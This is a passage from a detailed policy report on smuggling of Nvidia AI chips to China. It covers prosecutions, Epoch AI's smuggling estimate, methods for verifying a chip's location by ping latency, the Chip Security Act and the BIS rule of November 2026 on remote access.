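| Supermicro-linked servers | False end user, unmarked boxes, dummy servers | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty (October 2026); Liaw denies the charges; Chang not in court |
| Atlanta | Servers bought for Thailand but meant for China | Thailand | Three charged (March 2026) |
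| Earthmade Computer, California | False paperwork | Malaysia, Singapore | Lui arrested (October 2026) |

The smuggling depends mostly on a false end user, as in the earlier example of the forty diverted servers. Relabelling matters more when the goods leave from the United States, where a customs officer might recognise an Nvidia box. In Southeast Asia, it mainly helps hide the cargo from carriers and from anyone looking for US servers.

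The official notices in these cases do not mention a defendant using an AI model to forge a document, or an AI model producing a lead for investigators. The deceptions in the Supermicro case involved a warehouse and a hair dryer. The closest thing to an exception is the monitoring that led Commerce to Megaspeed, which could have been a classifier or an analyst reading shipping records.

Better software may not have helped much. A simple rule that compared orders with floor space would have flagged Company-1, and one that looked for sudden growth would have flagged Megaspeed, whose assets grew ninetyfold in a year. Supermicro's compliance staff raised the alarm without any such tool, and prosecutors say two insiders then got around them. Machine learning might be more useful against careful smugglers who keep their orders small, but they are less likely to end up in court, so these cases give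 no way to tell.

US officials are also tightening the rules on third countries. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department has said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would require licences, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

### What Nvidia could see

According to Patel, Nvidia has repeatedly said that it complies with export rules and cannot see what happens to its hardware after it leaves authorised channels. This is a reasonable point in a case like Supermicro's, where prosecutors say the defendants went to great lengths to fool the server maker, which sold to Company-1.

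Nvidia sometimes has much more information, though. Its staff counted the processors at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI also quotes an account in which a broker known as William placed a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Nvidia could hardly have overlooked Megaspeed as a customer. According to Senator Cotton's office, Megaspeed accounted for almost 2% of one US chip company's worldwide data-centre sales in a single year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in its 2025 financial year, so 2% would be about $2.3 billion, roughly in line with the assets in Megaspeed's accounts.

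Some of the chips reached Megaspeed through a subsidiary of the blacklisted server maker Inspur. Such a sale was a warning sign, but it could be legal for most of this period because the Affiliates Rule was not yet in force.

The legal question is how much a seller must find out about its customers. A letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee argues that Nvidia cannot waive or delegate its duty of due diligence. It cites BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or avoiding bad news about a customer, does not protect a company and would count against it in an enforcement case. The letter also calls it "extremely implausible" that Nvidia could police end users inside China when it had allegedly failed to stop the diversion of chips bound for Southeast Asia. This argument matters for the H200 licences, which depend on sellers screening their Chinese customers.

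Press reports in autumn 2026 shifted attention from Nvidia's procedures to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In October the Wall Street Journal reported that Singapore was concerned about his ties to Alice Huang. Singapore's home affairs ministry denied that the government or its officials had said so, and denied that it had conducted the investigation of her that the newspaper described. According to CNBC's account as relayed by Bot Mutiny, Jensen Huang left the company in November after reports of extramarital relationships, one of them with her, and returned later that month. A personal tie would be a conflict of interest if he had any say over sales to Megaspeed, but it would not be evidence that chips went to China.

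The government's role is also disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Eight days later the two departments published their timeline, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. Both accounts could be partly true, since Commerce may have stopped its own work because prosecutors took over, but the departments' statement did not mention the lawyer.

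A CBS News investigation in late November found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced Nvidia chips and that some had then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Due diligence on exports would miss the initial purchases because a sale inside the United States normally needs no export licence. The duty to ask about the end user falls mainly on the buyer when it sends the chips abroad. The planned licensing rule's exception for US-headquartered companies could apply to these buyers, depending on whether BIS considers where a company is based or who owns it.

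### From known cases to a total

Court cases cover only the smuggled chips that someone noticed. In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate meant to account for the rest. It covers chips physically moved into China through the end of 2025 and excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

The researchers first listed alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They converted each case into H100-equivalents (H100e) using the chips' speed on 8-bit numbers. On that measure, a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as roughly two and a half H100s. The total came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

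Around 90% of the known smuggling comes from two cases. The Supermicro-linked servers account for about 141,000 H100e, and the indictment in that case has not yet gone to trial. Megaspeed's missing chips account for about 111,000 H100e, and prosecutors have not charged the company. The other ten cases add up to about 30,000 H100e and range from a Singapore cloud company with 10,000 H100s to a college student with six A100s.

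Epoch AI next applies a discount for claims that may be false or exaggerated, assuming that the reports are about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. It then divides by a detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has become public by any route. The median rate is about 25%, which implies about three unreported chips for every chip in the known cases.

With the middle values, the sum is

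282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation rather than relying only on the middle values. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. The median for this half of the model is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The median is lower than 900,000 mainly because the simulation also discounts the two biggest cases individually. It treats the value of the Supermicro servers that reached China as somewhere between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and the number of Megaspeed chips as anywhere from none to 50,000. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. With the other 30,000, that makes 191,000 instead of 282,000, and the same sum gives

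191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

That accounts for most of the difference, and the rest depends on the shape of the distributions. If the simulation assigned higher probability to small numbers of Megaspeed chips than to large ones, so that its typical value was about 13,000 instead of 25,000, the result would be close to 530,000.

The sum also depends heavily on Megaspeed. It would fall to about 430,000 if the company's census accounted for every chip, and rise to about 790,000 if all 50,000 had gone to China.

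### The assumed detection rate

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on studies of other offences, which suggest that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The researchers argue that the rate should be higher for chips than for some other illicit trades, such as drugs, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. Hsu's plea, for example, covered eight months of exports.

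Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate in its main text, but a range of 10% to 60% in a note. The medians are 25% and 24.5%, so the choice of range hardly affects the central estimate. It has more effect on the low end of the total. In the simple sum, the total is 282,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80% and 376,000 at 60%. At 10%, the bottom of both ranges, it is about 2.3 million.

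A more serious problem is that the estimate applies one detection rate to schemes of every size. Dividing by 25% assumes that undetected smuggling is three times as large as detected smuggling. Two giant schemes make up nearly all of the detected total, so much of the undetected smuggling would probably have to come from giant schemes too. But auditors, reporters and rivals are more likely to notice a customer ordering billions of dollars' worth of servers than a broker moving a few hundred chips.

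If 60% of the computing power in very large schemes came to light but 15% of that in small ones, the discounted figures above would imply 215,000 H100e for the two large cases and 160,000 for the small ones, a total of 375,000. These rates are as much a guess as Epoch AI's, but they lie within its range and cut the total by more than a third.

Other factors suggest a higher total. The Justice Department took more than a year to bring charges over some shipments, so investigators probably know of schemes that were not yet public in April 2026. Epoch AI's list did not include the allegations against Earthmade Computer, announced in October. They involve more than $300 million of servers, which would make the case the third largest on the list by value.

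### The estimate from the resale market

Epoch AI checked the first estimate against a second one based on sales in China. Every smuggled chip has to reach a buyer there, so the number sold in China should roughly equal the number diverted abroad. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, and many vendors advertise and talk to reporters. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

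Epoch AI's model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors and a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, which gives about 118,000 chips. Because some buyers import chips through their own shell companies rather than vendors, Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the trade and divides by 0.82, which raises the estimate to 144,000.

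But the middle value understates the average, because a vendor who sells 12,000 chips raises the total far more than one who sells 204 lowers it. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 2,700 chips, and 75 vendors would sell about 200,000. Dividing by 0.82 as before brings the total close to 250,000. Estimates from the same reports can therefore differ by more than 100,000 chips, depending on how the model treats a few large sellers.

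Epoch AI's simulation assumes that vendors share good and bad years but also differ from one another. Drawing a single average for all the vendors would make the range of totals unrealistically wide. Drawing each vendor's sales separately would make it too narrow, because high and low draws would cancel out.

There was less reporting on how many vendors were active in 2025, so the interval widens to between 20 and 200. The model also allows for much larger sellers from April to July, when the H20 needed a licence. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of them.

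The market model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. That is reasonably close to the diversion model's 530,000, given how wide both ranges are. However, the two models are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several brokers appear in both lists of cases, and the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale may include some that went through Company-1.

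### Blending the two halves

Epoch AI's main estimate is a weighted average of the two models, with more weight on the diversion model because its cases are based on indictments with specific quantities. The median is 660,000 H100e, which would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. At the top of that interval, China would have obtained more AI computing power from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

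The blended median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the diversion side has more weight, because the simulation averages individual draws and both ranges have long upper tails. Suppose two models each give 300, 600 or 1,500 with equal probability, so both have a median of 600. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results (300, 450, 450, 600, 900, 900, 1,050, 1,050 and 1,500), with a median of 900. The median rises because a high draw from either model is enough to pull up the average, while a low average requires low draws from both.

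The same example shows why averaging narrows the interval. Each model gives its lowest value a third of the time, but their average is that low only one time in nine. The narrower interval is justified only if the two models' errors are unrelated. Since the models rely on some of the same cases and much of the same journalism, the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Choosing one of the models at random for each draw would have kept more of that uncertainty.

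### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two other groups have published estimates. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, started from the CNAS figure and projected it into 2025. Epoch AI set the medians beside its own:

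| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: earlier estimates | 136,000 (CNAS) | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 378,000 |
| Chips: Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e: earlier estimates | 103,000 (CNAS) | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 |
| H100e: Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(The yearly medians do not add up to the totals because the ranges are skewed.)

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than CNAS's in chips but 47% higher in computing power, because the two assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes about 83% were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly older A100s, while CNAS assumed about 67% were H100s or H200s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were Blackwell chips, citing the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times. The mix is easier to establish than the number of chips, because indictments and photographs often show the model.

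Each of the three medians falls inside the other two estimates' intervals, but these are not three independent confirmations. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and its sales per vendor from CNAS, and ChinaTalk built on the CNAS result. If journalists in 2024 counted the same shop twice under two names, or missed brokers who never advertise, all three estimates would share the error. Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist also gave Epoch AI feedback on its report, which may have improved it but hardly makes it more independent.

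The diversion half of Epoch AI's model is the main new evidence, and its weakest inputs should improve. Liaw's trial should test how many of Company-1's servers went to China, and a credible count at Megaspeed would replace a range of 0 to 50,000 with a single number. The gap in Malaysia's trade records provides another check that does not depend on vendor counts, although it covers only one route and may include lawful goods. None of these would measure the detection rate, which adds more uncertainty to the model than anything else.

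## Tests and cost models of checking where AI chips are

A chip seller knows what it shipped and to whom, but unless someone visits the site, it has only the buyer's word for where the chips are now. Location verification is any method of confirming where an exported chip is. Most current proposals rely on how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

### How a reply time limits distance

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in and sends back the result. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

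Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to reach the chip and return. A chip that replies in T milliseconds is therefore at most 100 × T km from the sender. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore pings a server that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The reply would take at least 3 ms, and might take 8 ms because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. An 8 ms reply would put the chip within 800 km of Singapore, which rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, and the mainland, which is farther. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 ms to reply, however good its connection.

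Network delays can make a chip seem farther from the server checking it than it is, but never nearer. A chip in Kuala Lumpur with a slow connection may therefore look as if it could be in China, but a chip in China cannot reply as quickly as one in Kuala Lumpur can. Where networks are poor, a provider may route even domestic traffic through another country. If the reply then takes 60 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, which rules out very little.

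The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign, which makes the chip seem farther away. If signing takes 4 of the 10 ms, the signal travelled for only 6 ms and the chip is within 600 km. The landmark's operator must be sure that no chip can sign faster before subtracting those 4 ms.

Operators can get a tighter estimate by having landmarks ping each other and recording how delay relates to distance on the real network. They might find that a 10 ms reply usually comes from within 500 km. But this estimate is statistical and would be wrong for a chip with an unusually direct connection, whereas the 1,000 km limit follows from the speed of light.

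### Chips that do not reply

A smuggler has no reason to let a chip in China reply to a landmark, so the usual sign of diversion would be a missing reply. But a chip also doesn't reply if its owner has switched it off, keeps it as a spare, or runs it on a network with no outside connection, or if it is in a shipping crate or a warehouse.

Suppose a system covers 200,000 chips. Smugglers have taken 2,000, none of which respond, and 3% of the rest are off for ordinary reasons. About 7,900 chips would then fail to respond, and one in four of them would be smuggled. That is a far better rate than a bank gets from name screening. Investigators could improve it by looking for whole orders that stop responding, since diversion tends to affect a whole order while ordinary faults affect scattered chips.

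The dummy servers that auditors allegedly saw in the Supermicro case had no working chips or keys, so they could not have answered a landmark. But the defendants could have said that the servers were in storage and not yet connected. A rule would have to set a deadline for the first reply. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks, so with a 60-day deadline the first alert would have come after they had gone, though perhaps in time to stop later orders.

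Location checks also miss remote access, because a chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whoever is renting it.

### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed comparison of ways to check a chip's location. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in September 2026. Feldgoise explained the method in an October 2026 interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*

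The study covers five types of method. An inspector can visit the site, view the hardware by video, or examine hardware that the owner mails in. Companies can track chips with inventory software. The fifth type is geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, pinging, and estimates based on which networks a chip connects to.

CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pinging met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning, for example, is precise outdoors, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls.

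Feldgoise and colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they modelled the cost of physical inspections and of pinging, and how many diverted chips each method could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pinging in any scenario.

The 10 million scenarios are combinations of assumptions, so their number is a poor measure of the evidence behind them. Nobody has run either method on a large fleet of chips and counted the diverted ones it found. Still, the ranking is probably more reliable than any forecast of the number of chips that pinging would catch. Each scenario applies both methods to the same smuggled chips, so the unknown amount of smuggling has little effect on the ranking, which depends mainly on how much each method costs and what share of those chips it finds.

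In a hypothetical case where controlled chips are spread over 5,000 sites and a visit costs $10,000, inspecting every site once costs $50 million. If pinging them all costs $12.5 million a year, it is more cost-effective as long as it finds more than a quarter as many diverted chips as the inspectors do. With only 1,000 sites, inspections would cost $10 million, and pinging would be less cost-effective unless it found over 25% more chips than the inspectors or needed fewer landmarks. CSET's result suggests that pinging stayed cheap enough to avoid this across the ranges it tried. CSET also expects pinging's cost advantage to grow as companies deploy more chips, because one set of landmarks can cover many sites.

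Counting detections per dollar leaves out deterrence. Feldgoise expects location checks to make smuggling more expensive, because smugglers would have to spend money getting around them, but he says the amount of smuggling this would prevent is unknowable. A detected chip is also only a lead, so CSET wants physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

CSET thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the serious limits of pinging. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays an account by Tech Times, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell whether a chip has moved between neighbouring data centres. A chip's country is harder to prove near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a 2 ms reply to a landmark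 there, which only places the chip within 200 km, would not prove that the chip was still in Vietnam. According to the same account, well-resourced adversaries could also make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

CSET recommends that BIS first accept any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. It also wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to report when it is somewhere else, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise the duty might fall on the last buyer, which in the Supermicro case would have been the firm accused of passing the chips on. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

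### The IAPS proposals

The think tank IAPS made an early case for pinging in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It argued that a delay-based check would be less precise than satellite positioning but much harder to fake, and that software alone could add it to existing chips.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives IAPS's cost estimates. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is the price of roughly 70 to 330 H100s at $37,500 each. The estimate covers the equipment but not the staff who would investigate chips that don't respond, and the staff could easily cost more.

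Researchers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia H100s using Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, so some of the dedicated servers may be unnecessary. The demonstration is useful evidence that the chips can do this, but much weaker evidence that it would work against smugglers, because nobody was trying to hide the hardware.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes methods that IAPS thinks governments could put in place within about a year. For checking location, these are on-site inspections, remote video inspections and pinging. Avellar would use pinging to detect problems first, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong.

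In a video inspection, an auditor directs someone at the data centre to walk through it with a camera. This is cheaper than a visit, and the auditor can ask to see a particular rack, so an old recording would not work. But Avellar warns that the owner could stage the scene or use AI to create a synthetic video feed. There is no publicly known case of this in chip smuggling. This risk and CSET's finding that video inspections are not secure enough are both reasons to treat video as a supplement. Physical visits are harder to fake, though the dummy servers suggest that a determined smuggler may try.

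An auditor could make faking harder by combining remote video inspections with landmark checks. The auditor would ask the operator to unplug a server on camera and check that the landmark lost contact with the same chips at that moment. A synthetic video alone would not be enough to pass. Neither IAPS nor CSET has published a test of this combination.

Avellar also proposes checks on who buys the chips and what they say they will use them for. Exporters would use software to search company filings for links to restricted firms and to compare a customer's declared use with its normal business. These checks would help before a sale but could not monitor the chips afterwards. They might have caught Janford Realtor, the property company accused of exporting AI processors, if a supplier had run them on the company itself.

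BIS could carry out these checks, require exporters to do them, or accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. Avellar favours a large role for the private sector because BIS has a small budget and old technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, nearly twice what Congress provided for 2026, but Avellar thinks even that would not be enough.

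### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has the largest working system. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips' location, power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing a Reuters report, describes a tool that uses the chips' security features and does not rely on satellite positioning.

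In early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, it said it would require Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool, for all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI processors) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

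The 100,000 figure measures coverage, not how well the software finds smuggled chips. Operators who volunteered for monitoring are probably among the least likely to smuggle, so even a perfect record with them would prove little. The number is also small relative to the market. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 processors alone.

Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. It also reports that, according to Nvidia, the signed replies behind Fleet Intelligence work only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin processors. That would leave out the H100s and H200s, which Epoch AI thinks made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024. Since the earlier demonstration used H100s, the obstacle may be Nvidia's current software rather than the chips.

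The requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, so a smuggler could still buy through a US front company, as prosecutors say happened in several cases. The customer also installs and runs the software, whereas CSET wants an independent body to run the landmarks.

One reseller's reaction suggests that much of the burden will be delays. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. But he said he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

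### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, backed a matching bill in the House. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the original version covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

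The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as existing techniques make this practicable. Once the rule takes effect, exporting a covered chip without a mechanism would be illegal.

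The bill does not require pinging. Periodic on-site audits would also count, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists signed statements from the companies themselves as another option. Commerce would decide which methods to accept. The choice matters because a smuggler can sign a false statement as easily as a false end-user certificate.

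Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This wording would cover chips that do not respond as well as those that respond from the wrong place, which matters if a missing response is the usual sign of smuggling.

Rehman, who says she or he has no legal experience, objects that the bill has become too slow:

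| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Set up reports of diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not arrive until four years after the bill became law. Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, which gives an owner time to move things. The Supermicro defendants are accused of preparing a warehouse for inspectors, which supports this concern.

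The text also leaves a gap because it covers only chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country. In Operation Gatekeeper, some buyers allegedly named US customers and then hid the export. Such buyers would not tell anyone that the chips needed a mechanism. Chipmakers could close the gap by putting the same firmware on every chip, including those for US customers.

### The dispute over the bill

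Supporters of location verification first cite the scale of smuggling and the small size of BIS. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, adds that the Trump administration's AI plan told the government to explore location verification. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues more modestly that even an imperfect system would give BIS an early signal and raise smugglers' risk of getting caught. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the bill's flexibility, which lets companies choose a method that suits them.

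Industry groups have attacked the bill mainly on feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a former particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much less doubtful in private, reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for many customers. It is now hard to argue that location checks are infeasible on Nvidia's newest chips, though it is still fair to call them untested against smugglers.

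A related objection is that a chip's location means little by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location checks alone, but it does little to weaken the case for using them to find chips that have left Singapore, which is the bill's purpose.

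Opponents also fear that tracking would create security holes. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are safe, and Nvidia replied that they have no kill switches or back doors and that adding either would be a bad idea. Critics of the bill compare it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund answers that location verification needs no such access. A landmark receives a chip's identity and measures its reply time, and the data on the chip stays private. Any new firmware still gives attackers more code to probe, so the risk is small but not zero.

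The surveillance question is less settled. The CAIS Action Fund says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering, with no live feed to the government. But the committee's version, as Rehman describes it, would let Commerce record the location and user of each advanced chip sent abroad. CSET's proposal also needs one body to know where every chip should be. A central register would make smuggling easier to detect, but it would also tempt hackers and annoy foreign customers.

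Industry groups told Congress in July 2025 that the requirements were "burdensome" and might not achieve their goals. IAPS's cost estimates for the equipment are tiny compared with the sales involved, while CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". Both could be right if most of the expense is in running the system and following up alerts.

The commercial objection is that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips will turn to other suppliers, above all China's Huawei. The CAIS Action Fund replies that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone. If Huawei can't supply its home market, it has few chips to sell elsewhere. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it will be in a few years, because China has been trying to expand production quickly. Buyers may also mind tracking less if every US chipmaker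 has to follow the same rule, because they couldn't avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Opponents were still trying to keep the chip bills out in November, and *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt (2026)) argued that including them would harm the US chip industry.

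On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the lawmakers needed. The same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to the committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

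As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act is not law. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. If the bill keeps the committee's deadlines and becomes law this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. Negotiators have not released the final text, so it is still unclear whether a company's own statement will be enough.

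## Rules on remote use of AI chips, and what they mean for compute governance

Location verification can confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia, but the person using it may be in Shanghai. Until November 2026, US export rules generally allowed such remote use.

### Why Chinese firms could rent what they could not buy

A customer who rents a chip sends code and data to the data centre where it stays and gets the results back, and for years BIS did not regard this as exporting anything. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, traces that view to three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of whatever its customer makes with it. In 2011 it added that a cloud provider needs no licences for its foreign IT staff just because customers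 keep controlled data on its network. In 2014 it decided that letting people use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

BIS wrote these opinions about particular facts, well before companies rented thousands of chips to train AI models, but the opinions still stood when BIS restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence. OFAC's sanctions cover services as well as goods, so a US provider still could not rent chips to a company on OFAC's list.

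Chinese firms needed someone else to own the hardware. According to Liu (2026), *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, their overseas subsidiaries could not freely buy advanced chips even before Washington issued new guidance in June 2026. Lawyers saw that guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction, though Beijing criticised it.

CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, used Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. Megaspeed later provided remote access on a far larger scale, building data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and selling the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia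 hardware*. In early 2026 IST called cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that could not import the chips.

Smuggling estimates, including Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, leave out remote use. Renting chips was not an offence, so there are no indictments or seizures from which to estimate its scale. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify the practice when it announced its rule. The best evidence would be the providers' contracts and bills, which are private.

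### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS announced an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. An interim final rule applies while the agency collects comments, which in this case are due by 19 January 2027. The rule's stated aim is to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a detailed account of the rule, which contains two main licence requirements:

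| | Data centres with restricted customers | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | The exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is based there | Any export, re-export or transfer of the covered chips to or within one of the five |
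| Main exception | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, with reporting | End users based in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, with reporting |

BIS's list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, Country Group D:5, includes China (which for this purpose covers Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS chose the five other countries because it thinks they present a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, and it will review applications for them case by case. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

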